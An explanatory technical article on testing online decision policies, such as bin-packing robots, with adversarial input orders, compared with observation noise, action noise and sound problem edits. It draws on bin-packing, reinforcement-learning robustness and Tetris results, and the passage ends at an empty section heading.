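# Testing learned policies with adversarial input orders instead of observation noise

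## Online decisions and why input order matters

An order attack tests a decision-making system by changing only the order in which genuine inputs reach it. For example, boxes on a conveyor keep their true sizes and requests for ad space keep their true contents, but an attacker chooses their sequence to make the system do badly. The attacker is a procedure, which can be a trial of every order, a search among them, or a second learned system. Order attacks make sense where inputs arrive one at a time and decisions can't be reversed. Observation perturbation, a more familiar test, instead alters the numbers a system observes, usually by a small bounded amount.

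### Policies and what they do not control

A policy is a rule that maps an observation to an action. It can be simple enough to state in a sentence, or it can be a large neural network. The state is the situation in which the policy acts, and the reward is a number that scores the outcome. Li and Xu (2026), in *Spatial Heuristic Strategy based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning for Online 3D Bin Packing*, give a typical formulation for a machine that loads boxes into a container. The state consists of the box to place next and a list of the boxes already inside, each with its position, dimensions and rotation. The action is a position and a rotation for the next box, which must stay within the container's walls and not overlap any other box.

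Reinforcement learning produces such a policy by trial and error. A training program runs the current policy through many episodes, each lasting from the empty container until packing stops. It adds up the reward in each episode and adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that led to high totals more likely. This raises the average total over the inputs the program happens to draw. An order that appears once in a hundred thousand episodes barely affects that average, so training alone gives little reason to expect the policy to handle it well.

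Loading boxes as they arrive is an online problem, which means each input needs an irrevocable decision before the next one appears. The state consists of the packed container, which results from the policy's own decisions, and the stream of boxes, which comes from outside and which the policy cannot change.

Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, build a formal model on this split. Write $x_t$ for the part of the state that the policy affects, $a_t$ for its action and $\xi_t$ for the outside input at step $t$. Then

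$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, \xi_t),$$

where $f$ is a known rule such as the geometry of the container. The next input may depend on earlier inputs but never on an action. Their main example is a cloud operator who assigns virtual machines to servers. Putting one machine on a particular rack does not change which requests come next, yet the later requests go a long way to decide whether the placement was a good one. The outside part is often where the uncertainty lies. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, observe that in many practical systems it accounts for most of the randomness.

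With this split, anyone who has a recorded stream can replay it to any policy and compute what that policy would have earned, as Sinclair and colleagues state. Replay is valid because the policy's actions cannot influence the recorded inputs. An evaluator can therefore take a day's boxes, rearrange them and run the policy again. If the policy has no randomness, its score depends only on the sequence.

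An attacker who picks each box after seeing how the container has been filled makes the sequence depend on the policy's actions, unlike in ordinary operation. But the finished sequence is still a fixed list, so replaying it to the same deterministic policy from the same starting point reproduces the failure.

A low score may only mean that the inputs were hard, so a score needs something to stand beside it. The usual yardstick is the offline optimum, the best result possible for a planner who knows the whole input sequence in advance. The competitive ratio is an online policy's result divided by the offline optimum, taken at the worst input. Albers, Khan and Ladewig (2020), in *Best Fit Bin Packing with Random Order Revisited*, write it for packing problems as

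$$R_A = \sup_I \frac{A(I)}{\mathrm{OPT}(I)},$$

where $A(I)$ is the number of bins that policy $A$ uses on the list $I$, and $\mathrm{OPT}(I)$ is the smallest number that would do. A ratio of 1 is perfect and anything above it is waste. (Where the score is something to maximize, such as the share of a container filled, the ratio lies below 1 and the worst input is the one that makes it smallest.)

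The offline optimum is a severe standard because the planner has information that no policy could have, so some of a policy's distance from it comes from not knowing the future. In an example from Sinclair and colleagues, a sailor must choose between two routes before knowing the wind. With an east wind, which has probability 0.49, the first route takes 100 units of time and the second takes 1. With a west wind, they take 50 and 51. The sailor should always choose the second route, which averages 26.5 units against 74.5 for the first. On west-wind days, a planner with foresight would take the first route and save one unit, so the sailor falls short of the offline optimum without having made a mistake. The same kind of gap appears on a larger scale in packing. Epstein and Levin report in *Lower Bounds for Several Standard Bin Packing Algorithms* that the best competitive ratio any online packing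 algorithm can guarantee over all lists is 5/3.

### Packing boxes from a conveyor

In online 3D bin packing, a conveyor brings cuboid boxes to a robot, which must place each one before it can reach the next. In *Adjustable Robust Reinforcement Learning for Online 3D Bin Packing*, Pan, Chen and Lin (2023) use a policy that observes the boxes already packed, a limited number of upcoming boxes, and a set of candidate positions for the first upcoming box. The policy chooses one of these positions, the remaining boxes move up, and a new box joins the end of the queue. This repeats until the policy can pack nothing more. It then receives its only reward, which equals the utilization, the share of the container's volume that is filled. Other designs, such as the one in *Deliberate Planning of 3D Bin Packing on Packing Configuration Trees* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), give a reward for each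 box as it is placed, proportional to its volume. Without discounting, both kinds of reward rank finished containers the same way.

This technology already works in an industrial warehouse, where Zhao and colleagues ran a packing robot for 363 episodes. It stacked 6,891 boxes, about 19 to a pallet, at an average utilization of 57.4%. Real boxes do not arrive in random order. *RoboBPP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such robots, includes 16,767 time-ordered records from a household goods manufacturer, where identical boxes come off the line in long runs. Its tests use consecutive sequences from that factory. For an office supplies vendor, the benchmark instead draws boxes according to each type's share of the orders, and for a furniture maker it samples at random, so the test order in those two datasets comes from the benchmark's sampling.

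Results from Zhao and colleagues give an idea of how much input order can matter. In simulation, with all six box orientations allowed and no stability check, their policy reached 86.0% utilization when it knew only the current box. Utilization rose to 90.8% when the policy had a preview of nine more boxes and a planner to use it, and to 95.0% when the robot could pick any of the ten boxes. Ten boxes were known in both of the last two cases, so the final gain of about four points comes from the freedom to choose which box to pack next, though part of it may come from leaving awkward boxes on the belt rather than from ordering them well. An attacker who controls the order has the same freedom and uses it to lower utilization.

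Pan and colleagues argue that policies trained for good average utilization often fail on hard sequences, and that few studies had tested for this. It is difficult to follow by eye how a hard sequence causes these failures in three dimensions, but the one-dimensional version of the problem is small enough to work through completely.

### Five items in ten orders

Suppose items of sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 must be packed into as few bins as possible. Each bin holds 6 units, and the supply of bins is unlimited. The items arrive one at a time, and none may move once packed. The policy is Best Fit, which Hebbar, Khan and Sreenivas (2024), in *Bin Packing under Random-Order*, call one of the most widely used bin-packing algorithms. Best Fit puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it, and opens a new bin only when no open bin has room.

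The sizes add up to 12, so two bins can hold everything only if both are exactly full. One bin must get the two 3s and the other the three 2s. A planner who has the whole list can always arrange this, so the offline optimum is 2 in every order. As Epstein and Levin put it, the permutation has no meaning for an offline solution, because the offline problem takes a set of items and not a sequence.

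Best Fit does not always reach it. The table traces two orders that differ only by a swap of the second and third items.

| Step | Good order: 2, 2, 3, 2, 3 | Bad order: 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 2 opens bin A. Load: A 2 | The 2 opens bin A. Load: A 2 |
| 2 | The 2 fits in A. Load: A 4 | The 3 fits in A. Load: A 5 |
| 3 | The 3 would overfill A and opens B. Loads: A 4, B 3 | The 2 would overfill A and opens B. Loads: A 5, B 2 |
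| 4 | The 2 fits in either bin; A is fuller. Loads: A 6, B 3 | The 2 fits only in B. Loads: A 5, B 4 |
| 5 | The 3 fits in B. Loads: A 6, B 6 | The 3 fits in neither and opens C. Loads: A 5, B 4, C 3 |

In the bad order, step 2 puts a 3 and a 2 in the same bin. This brings the bin's load to 5, and no item is small enough to fill the last unit. The remaining items total 7 units and a second bin holds only 6, so a third bin is unavoidable after step 2, although it does not open until the last item arrives.

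The five items have ten distinct orders. Best Fit needs two bins in the four orders whose first two items have the same size (33222, 22332, 22323 and 22233) and three bins in the other six. A random shuffle makes each order equally likely, so the average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6 bins. An attacker who controls the whole order can force three bins every time. Epstein and Levin prove a general count that treats equal items as distinguishable and gives 48 two-bin permutations out of 120, which is also four in ten. The example is the smallest troublesome member of a family that Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Being Difficult*, found with the help of a language model.

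The items and the optimum are the same in all ten orders, so the extra bin is due to the policy rather than to harder items. Best Fit can still be a reasonable policy. A rule that never mixed sizes would pack these five items into two bins in every order, but it would also use two bins for a list of just one 3 and one 2, where one is enough. At step 2 of the bad order, Best Fit has no information that distinguishes the two lists. The attack shows that Best Fit fills gaps early and identifies the orders in which doing so uses an extra bin.

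The argument is weaker in one respect for a real conveyor. In the five-item problem, a planner who knows the full sequence can send any item to any bin at any time, so the order doesn't affect the planner's result. A robot that loads from above has to build upwards from the floor. If a large flat box that belongs at the bottom arrives last, even a planner who knew the full sequence might do worse than with the same boxes in a better order. Part of the performance a packing robot loses under an order attack may therefore be lost under every policy.

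Shuffling would quickly expose the five-item failure, since six orders in ten produce it. A failure can be much harder to find in longer lists. *Random-Order Models* (Gupta and Singla, 2020) describes a list of $n$ items, half of them slightly smaller than half a bin and half slightly larger, which a planner can match into $n/2$ full bins. If all the smaller items come first, Best Fit pairs them with one another in $n/4$ bins, then needs another $n/2$ bins for the larger items, which must each go in a separate bin. With 1,000 items, it uses 750 bins instead of 500. If the same items are shuffled at random, however, Best Fit is close to optimal for large $n$. An evaluator who tried thousands of shuffles would very likely rate the policy as excellent and never find the order that makes it use 50% more bins than necessary. Best Fit's competitive ratio, which measures the worst case over all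 lists, is higher still, at 1.7.

An evaluator cannot test every order of a realistic stream, since fifty boxes of different sizes can arrive in about 3 × 10<sup>64</sup> orders, so they have to search for bad ones. Finding one proves that the failure exists and gives a sequence that anyone can replay. It does not show how often such a sequence will occur in service, or whether a different policy would have done better on it.

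## What noise on observations and actions tests, and what it misses

The usual attacks on learned policies alter what the policy observes or the action it has chosen, but leave the stream of inputs unchanged. In the equation $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, \xi_t)$ from the previous section, a policy normally chooses $a_t$ after observing $x_t$ and $\xi_t$. An observation perturbation gives the policy false values of $x_t$ or $\xi_t$, while the true values still determine the next state. Noise on actions leaves the observation true but replaces $a_t$ with $a_t + \delta_t$ before it takes effect. An order attack rearranges the sequence $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_T$ without perturbing observations or actions.

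### Noise within a norm ball

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard formal model of observation perturbation in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They start from a Markov decision process, the basic model of reinforcement learning, which has states, actions, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later rewards less weight. For every state $s$, they add a set $B(s)$ of false states that an attacker may show the policy in place of $s$. They call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

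In most experiments $B(s)$ is a norm ball:

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single number, and the budget $\epsilon$ caps it. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker may raise or lower every number in the observation by up to 0.1, all at the same time. The lowest value that such an attacker can force on a fixed policy $\pi$ satisfies

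$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s, a, s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right].$$

Only the policy receives the false state $\hat{s}$. The reward and the next state depend on the true state $s$, so the attacker can do harm only by making the policy output a worse action.

Solving this equation exactly is impractical for images or robot sensors, so attackers usually follow a gradient. The fast gradient sign method takes one step,

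$$\tilde{o} = o + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_o \mathcal{L}(\pi, o)\right),$$

where $o$ is the true observation and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the policy's output lies from the right answer. Reinforcement learning supplies no right answers. As *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a testing tool, explains, Huang and colleagues got round this in 2017 by treating the policy's own preferred action as correct and pushing the observation away from it. Projected gradient descent repeats the step several times and keeps the result inside the ball. A further option is to train the attacker itself by reinforcement learning, with the victim's reward turned negative. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacking agents that learn a predictive model of their world from images, writes that objective as

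$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the attacker's parameters, $r_t$ for the victim's reward and $\delta_t$ for the noise at step $t$. Noise on actions usually has the same kind of bound. It suits actions that are continuous quantities, such as the torque of a motor.

In early experiments, tiny changes had large effects. Zhang and colleagues attacked a policy that won every point in the video game Pong, for a score of 21. When the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range, the policy lost every point and scored −21. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the strongest attack cut the average reward from 3,168 to 734. Random noise within the same size limit cut it only to 2,915, so most of the damage came from the direction of the changes, not their size.

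Researchers are still developing these attacks. In *RAT* (2025), Bai, Liu and colleagues used bounded noise to make simulated robot arms do what the attacker chose, such as opening a drawer that the arm was supposed to close. The attack succeeded in 72.5% to 99% of attempts across eight tests, while random noise succeeded in at most 5.5%. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack on robot controllers that is prepared from recorded demonstrations, without querying the controller.

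The damage from noise varies widely between tasks. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defense over 115,200 episodes, all with norm-bounded noise. On a scale where 1 is unattacked performance, projected gradient descent lowered one undefended agent's score to 0.59 in a lunar landing game. In a highway driving simulation, undefended agents stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 under every attack. Some defenses did more harm than the attacks. A detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones lowered one highway agent's score from 1.00 to 0.15.

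### The case against noise in packing

Pan and colleagues argue that this kind of noise is a poor fit for online packing. Adding continuous noise to the state may not correspond to anything that happens in a warehouse, and altering the recorded contents of the container can break the physical rules of packing. They therefore train an attacker to change the order of the boxes instead. The strength of their argument depends on which number in the packing state the attacker changes, because the numbers mean different things.

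Noise on the observed container can produce an impossible arrangement of boxes. Suppose one box occupies the space from 0 to 30 cm along a wall and its neighbor the space from 30 to 50 cm. If the attacker shifts the first box 1 cm toward its neighbor in the observation, the two boxes overlap, and no series of legal placements could have led there. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a valid state as one that some policy could reach from the starting distribution, so a container with overlapping boxes is invalid. A false size for an upcoming box may be valid. A reading of 2.1 instead of 2 is possible if boxes come in every size, but not if the supplier ships only whole sizes.

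Adding noise to actions raises a similar problem. The policy in Pan and colleagues' formulation picks one position from a list of candidates, so adding 0.1 to "the fourth position" is meaningless. Noise could instead shift the chosen coordinates by 1 cm, but that might push the box into a wall or a neighboring box.

Changing the item sizes can also change the offline optimum. The five items of sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 fit exactly into two bins of 6 units. If an attacker actually enlarges the three small items to 2.1, the five items total 12.3, which is more than two bins can hold, so the offline optimum rises to three bins. Best Fit still uses three bins in the bad order, but this is now the best possible result and no longer a failure of the policy.

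This is easy to notice with five items. With several hundred boxes, an evaluator would have to solve a hard packing problem for every altered list to learn whether the attack had found a weakness in the policy or made the task harder. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem in training, where an overly aggressive attack can make the task effectively unsolvable, leaving the policy nothing to learn from.

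In the state-adversarial model, the adversary changes only the reading of an item's size, so the items and the offline optimum stay the same. For example, Best Fit packs the good order 2, 2, 3, 2, 3 into two bins of capacity 6. If the fourth item reads as 2.1, it appears too large for the 2 units left in the first bin, so Best Fit puts it in the second bin with the 3. Neither bin then has room for the last 3, which needs a third bin. An error in the other direction is worse because it can make a placement invalid. If an item of size 2.1 reads as 2, Best Fit assigns it to a bin that already holds 4. The load would be 6.1, so the container rejects the placement.

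These failures are real, but they come from not allowing for measurement error, and a safety margin or a better scale would fix them. They are little evidence of whether the policy makes sound commitments when it has the right sizes. A policy can be immune to noise and still fail on just as many input orders. Suppose every size is a whole number and the policy rounds each reading to the nearest whole number before it applies Best Fit. Noise below 0.5 cannot change any decision, so an attacker with a budget of 0.4 achieves nothing, but the policy still uses three bins in six of the ten possible orders.

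This fits a theorem from Zhang and colleagues. They prove that

$$\max_{s}\left\{V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right\} \le \alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\right),$$

where $V_\pi$ is the policy's value without an attacker, $\alpha$ is a constant that does not depend on the policy, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how much two probability distributions over actions differ. A policy that acts almost identically throughout each ball therefore loses little to observation noise. Their defense trains policies to have this property. But the property concerns states that lie close together, while a bad order leads the policy through a series of true states and harms it by what it does in each.

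An attacker with a small budget also cannot imitate a change of order. The good order 2, 2, 3, 2, 3 and the bad order 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 differ in two places by 1 each, ten times a budget of 0.1. Raising the budget to 1 would allow the swap, but it would also allow many lists that misstate the items' sizes, such as five items of size 3.

### Consistency with what came before

An observation can be possible on its own but inconsistent with the previous one, as when a box measures 30 cm on the conveyor and then 31 cm in the container. Sun and colleagues call an observation history-aligned if the environment could have produced it given the policy's earlier observations. They call a sequence of observations trajectory-faithful if it stays close to the true states.

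There is evidence that the usual attacks often fail the first of these conditions. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) gave the victim a detector trained on ordinary episodes and set to a 3% false alarm rate. It caught two standard kinds of observation attack nearly 100% of the time. Ten people who watched videos of two simple tasks also recognized the attacked episodes with high accuracy. However, these results come mainly from the larger of two noise budgets, and Sun and colleagues regard norm-bounded noise as both history-aligned and trajectory-faithful when the budget is small.

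Another criticism of small noise is that it hardly changes what an image shows. A pedestrian on a crosswalk is still there after an attacker has altered every pixel a little. In a road-crossing game, seven norm-bounded attacks on a policy with a strong defense left its reward between 28.5 and 30.8. Changing the content of the images reduced the reward to as low as 10.6. The noise budget is hard to set for images because small noise preserves the scene's meaning, while large noise is easy to spot.

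An order attack avoids this compromise. Every box is real and the container holds what the policy put there, so each observation is accurate and follows from the one before. However, the order may be one that no warehouse would produce.

### Where noise is the right test

The objection from Pan and colleagues is easy to overstate, because cameras and scales do make errors. Zhang and colleagues motivate their model with sensor error, using the example of a car that crashes into a wall because it plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position. A packing robot has the same problem when its camera measures a 30.4 cm box as 30.0 cm. If its gripper slips by a centimeter, that is noise on actions.

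Deliberate attacks on perception also work outside simulation. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained a small wheeled robot to drive around an enclosure by camera without hitting anything. They computed an image that would induce a bad action such as a collision, printed it, and mounted it in the robot's field of view, which did not require breaking into the robot's software. They tried 50 viewing angles. With the image straight ahead, the attack succeeded 55% of the time when they had access to the policy's internals and 50% when they could only query it. Success fell to between 29% and 48% when they mounted the image to one side, above or below.

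The same team also attacked simulated robots by changing the physics, such as the mass of body parts, by up to 10%. They consider this a more realistic risk than attacks on observations, because an attacker needs access only to the surroundings, not to the policy's software. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two settings, since researchers use the word "robust" for both. When the physics changes, the policy still observes the true state, but its actions have different effects. An order attack resembles this more than it resembles observation noise, because the policy's information stays correct and the attack changes what comes next.

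So the objection holds for the part of a packing system that decides where boxes go, at least when it works from reliable dimensions, but not for the parts that measure boxes and move the arm. Noise reproduces errors that those parts make every day, and an order attack with perfect measurements would miss them.

### Edits that keep the optimum known

A third approach, between adding noise and reordering, is to change the problem itself so that the new best answer is provable. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, did this for neural networks that solve logic and routing problems. They call an edit sound if the correct answer to the edited problem is certain, and efficient if that answer can be found without a solver.

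Their logic problem, satisfiability, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes every clause true. Take the formula ($v_1$ or $v_2$ or not $v_3$) and ($v_1$ or $v_3$). Setting $v_1$ and $v_3$ to true and $v_2$ to false satisfies it. An attacker who knows this solution can add or delete terms as long as every clause keeps at least one term that the solution makes true. For example, deleting "$v_2$" and "not $v_3$" from the first clause leaves $v_1$, so the old solution still works. Deleting terms from a formula that has no solution cannot create one, provided that no clause becomes empty.

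The routing problem is the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. Here the attacker adds a point $Z$. Inserting it between two points $A$ and $B$ costs a detour of

$$\Delta(A, B) = d(A, Z) + d(B, Z) - d(A, B),$$

where $d$ is the distance. Suppose that $P$ and $Q$ are neighbors on the old shortest route and that no other pair of points offers an equal or smaller detour. Then the new shortest route is the old one with $Z$ inserted between $P$ and $Q$. The reason is short. Remove $Z$ from any new route, and what remains is a route through the old points, which cannot be shorter than the old optimum. The detour that $Z$ added to it cannot be smaller than $\Delta(P, Q)$. Every new route is therefore at least as long as the old optimum plus $\Delta(P, Q)$, and inserting $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ achieves exactly that length.

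Because Geisler and colleagues knew the correct answers, they could attribute errors to the networks. NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a formula has a solution, was right on 89% of ordinary test problems and 50% of attacked ones. Attacks that changed 0.2% of the terms in solvable formulas made it misclassify more than half of them, while random edits of the same size had almost no effect. Ten more rounds of training that included attacked problems raised its accuracy on attacked problems only from 50% to 54%. Adding five points to 20-point problems made a routing network's routes more than 2% longer than optimal. Geisler and colleagues stress that the edited problems are valid, not anomalies. Such edits can also have ordinary causes, as when a delivery company gains a customer and adds a point to its route.

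Later studies have relaxed the requirement of a known answer. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 method by Lu and colleagues that edits the connections of a graph under a guarantee that the best achievable cost gets no worse. This guarantee is weaker, but it is enough to attribute a rise in a solver's cost to the solver, because the edit did not make the higher cost unavoidable. Pan and colleagues note that the method applies only to offline problems on graphs, which excludes a conveyor.

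Liu and colleagues work without any guarantee. They attack learned solvers that must balance several objectives at once, such as two different measures of a route's length, by changing a problem's numbers step by step in the direction that raises the solver's loss. They then use a classical solver's result on each altered problem as the reference. The learned solvers fell short of that reference by up to 4.3% in vehicle routing and 7.1% in a knapsack problem. The altered problems also lowered the classical solvers' scores, so comparing a learned solver only with its own earlier score would have overstated its weakness. The reference is not always the true optimum, since one learned solver that they had retrained on hard problems beat the classical one by 2.2% in vehicle routing.

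Reordering the list in classical bin packing is the simplest kind of sound edit because it leaves the optimum unchanged. But an order attack exploits a policy's need to commit to each decision before the next input arrives. The networks in these studies receive the whole problem at once, so their errors do not come from that weakness. The table compares the tests as they would apply to a packing robot.

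| Test | What changes | Failures it can reveal | Offline optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on observations | The readings of sizes and positions | Decisions that a small measurement error overturns | Unchanged if the boxes themselves stay the same |
| Noise on actions | Where the box actually ends up | Placements with no tolerance for an imprecise arm | Unchanged, but possibly out of reach with an imprecise arm |
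| Edits with a known optimum | The set of boxes | Poor results on slightly different problems | Changes by a known amount |
| Order attack | The sequence of genuine boxes | Early placements that waste space once later boxes arrive | Unchanged in classical bin packing; may change when a robot loads from above |

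## Deciding what the attacker may change

Before running an order attack, an evaluator has to decide what the attacker controls, when it must commit to its choices, and what information it has about the policy. The test will miss real failures if the attacker has too little power, but an attacker with too much can defeat every policy, which makes the result uninformative.

### From a fixed set to free choice

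The attacker may reorder a fixed set of inputs, such as the boxes that arrived on one day. In classical bin packing, reordering does not change the offline optimum as long as the policy receives the whole set. But if a container is full after 30 of 50 boxes, an attacker who orders all 50 also decides which 20 the robot never packs.

An attacker with a visible window has less control. It sees the next $N$ inputs and picks the one that the policy gets first. The others keep their order, and one new input joins at the end. Pan and colleagues attack packing policies this way. Their attacker observes the container and the window and moves one box to the front. It ignores the order of the rest because it can choose again before the policy packs another box. This is the most realistic option for a conveyor, where neighboring boxes could easily have arrived in the opposite order.

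An attacker with a catalogue of inputs may serve any of them at any step, any number of times. This setup suits a system whose users can send whatever they want, and it can expose failures on mixtures of inputs that don't occur in any recorded day. An attacker can also write new inputs, as some attacks on ad allocation do. In both cases, changing the inputs can also change the offline optimum.

### How a window limits the attack

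The window size acts as the attacker's budget, much as $\epsilon$ does for observation noise. In the earlier five-item example, bins hold 6 units and the stream is 2, 2, 2, 3, 3. Best Fit needs a third bin only if the first two items it receives differ in size. An attacker with a window of 2 sees only 2s at each of the first two steps, so it has to serve a 2 both times, and Best Fit then needs only two bins whatever follows. With a window of 3, the attacker serves a 2, which brings the first 3 into view, and then serves that 3, which forces a third bin.

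| Window | Orders the attacker can produce | Orders that cost a third bin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 10 | 6 |

A window of $N$ lets an input move forward by at most $N-1$ places, but the attacker can hold an input back indefinitely. An evaluator who considers long delays unrealistic has to limit them separately.

A list of $n$ different items has $n!$ orders. An attacker with a window of $N$ items has at most $N$ choices at each step, so it can produce at most $N^T$ sequences over $T$ steps. For 50 boxes and a window of 5, that limit is $5^{50}$, or about 9 × 10<sup>34</sup>, compared with 3 × 10<sup>64</sup> orders without the window. Even with the window, there are far too many sequences to try them all.

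The comparison can reverse when packing stops before the stream ends. Over 30 steps, a window of 20 allows up to $20^{30}$ sequences, about 10<sup>39</sup>, while a fixed set of 30 boxes has only about 3 × 10<sup>32</sup> orders. The window allows more because the attacker also chooses which 30 of the 49 boxes that come into view to serve.

An attacker with a large window can do everything one with a small window can, so the policy's worst case never improves as the window size $N$ grows. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, one learned policy filled 76.6% of the container without an attack, 63.6% against a window of 5 and 40.5% against a window of 20. They deliberately limit the window because an attacker with a large one tends to pick small boxes, which changes the mix of sizes as well as the order.

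### When no policy could pass

An attacker who can choose freely from a catalogue can make a test impossible to pass. The boxes in that simulation have sides of 1 to 5 units, and the container is a cube with sides of 10. The attacker could send only cubes with sides of 4. Two fit along each edge of the container, so it holds at most eight, which fill 512 of its 1,000 cubic units. A policy whose utilization fell from 76.6% to 51.2% under this attack would still have packed as many boxes as could fit.

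In the well-studied video game Tetris, pieces of seven shapes, each made of four squares, drop onto a board one at a time. The player chooses where each one lands, full rows disappear, and the game ends when a piece no longer fits. *Tetris is Hard, Even to Approximate* recounts the early results. John Brzustowski proved that a machine can force a loss if it chooses each piece in reaction to the player's moves. Heidi Burgiel then proved that a fixed sequence alternating the two zigzag pieces, S and Z, is enough to force a loss, so the machine doesn't need to react.

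On the standard board of 10 columns and 20 rows, every player loses to Burgiel's sequence within 69,600 pieces. Gehnen and Venier (2024), in *Tetris Is Not Competitive*, reduced this to 435. Their sequence alternates batches of S pieces with batches of Z pieces. The player's best response to a batch is to stand the pieces upright and spread them evenly over the five pairs of columns. This leaves two rows in a checkerboard pattern, which the other piece cannot clear in the next batch. Any other response eventually blocks at least two more rows. After nine batches 18 rows are blocked, and the five pieces of the last batch do not all fit in the two that remain. Knowing the whole sequence in advance does not help, so the offline optimum is also a loss.

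Gehnen and Venier also construct sequences that a planner who knows the whole sequence can survive but a player with a limited preview cannot. On a nearly full board, the attacker sends a piece that can go in more than one place. It then repeats a loop of pieces that always returns the board to the same state, enough times that the player cannot see past the loop when placing the first piece. Finally, it sends pieces that would fit only if the player had chosen differently. The loss looks like a failure of the policy when measured against the offline optimum, although no other policy with the same preview could have avoided it.

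Whether any player can pass the test also depends on what counts as success. The blog post *Can you be sure to clear a line at Tetris?*, by a3nm, describes a computed strategy that always clears at least one row within 13 pieces, even if an opponent chooses every piece after watching the player's moves, but no player can survive forever against that opponent.

Many modern versions of the game restrict the order instead, using a generator called the 7-bag randomizer that deals the pieces in groups of seven. *Tetris with Few Piece Types* (2024) explains that each group contains every shape once, in one of 7! = 5,040 orders. Free choice would allow 7<sup>7</sup> = 823,543 sequences of the same length. With the bags, at most four S and Z pieces can come in a row, where two groups meet, so the long batches in the losing sequence can't occur.

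Gehnen and Venier report that when pieces are dealt in bags, a player on a standard board can survive forever if they can see the next three pieces and hold one for later. The Hard Drop Tetris Wiki describes the method, which divides the board into the four left columns, the two middle columns and the four right columns, each with its own pieces. Without bags, according to the same wiki, some sequences beat even a player who can hold a piece and knows the whole sequence in advance.

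An evaluator of a packing robot could borrow this idea and let the attacker rearrange boxes only within successive groups. Unlike a window, this also limits how long the attacker can hold a box back. The offline optimum could still be hard to compute. *Tetris is Hard with Just One Piece Type* (2026) proves that deciding whether a player can clear a given board with a known sequence is NP-hard, even if the sequence comes from a 7-bag randomizer. No known method is fast on all large cases of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

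### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker, also called oblivious, chooses the whole sequence before the policy makes its first move. An adaptive attacker chooses each input after observing the policy's earlier actions. *To buy or not to buy* (2025) also describes a semi-adaptive attacker, which commits to a larger collection of inputs and adapts within it. An attacker that reorders one day's boxes while watching the container fill closely resembles a semi-adaptive one.

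An attacker who knows a deterministic policy gains nothing by adapting to its responses, because the attacker can work them all out in advance. *Randomization Helps in Online Graph Exploration* (2026) states the general result that a deterministic algorithm has the same competitive ratio against adaptive and non-adaptive attackers.

If the policy makes random choices, an adaptive attacker, which sees those choices, can do more damage than a fixed attacker, which sets its inputs in advance. In an example from *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026), a computer's cache holds one of two memory pages. A request for the other page is a miss, and after each miss the program picks at random which of the two pages to keep. An adaptive attacker sees each pick and requests the other page, so every request misses. A fixed attacker has to guess, so the chance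 that all $n$ of its requests miss is $1/2^n$, or 1 in 1,024 for ten requests.

Randomness protects a policy only from an attacker that cannot see the random outcomes. *Randomization Helps in Online Graph Exploration* notes that the best randomized algorithm has no better competitive ratio than the best deterministic one when the attacker is adaptive and performance is measured against the offline optimum.

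Learned packing policies usually assign a probability to each possible position. The evaluator can let the policy draw a position at random according to these probabilities or make it take the most probable one. If the policy draws at random, a sequence that an adaptive attacker found in one run may do little harm in the next, so the evaluator has to replay the sequence many times and average the results.

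*Secretary Problems with Interactive Ordinal Queries* (Soto and Valdevenito, 2026) follows the usual convention that the attacker may know the algorithm and the inputs, but not the algorithm's private random draws. This assumption is cautious because a failure that an attacker misses only for lack of information may still occur by chance. In practice, an attacker rarely needs to inspect the policy. Pan and colleagues train a separate attacker for each packing policy. The attacker learns from the utilization the policy reaches, which requires many runs but no access to the policy's parameters.

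### Order models and what they guarantee

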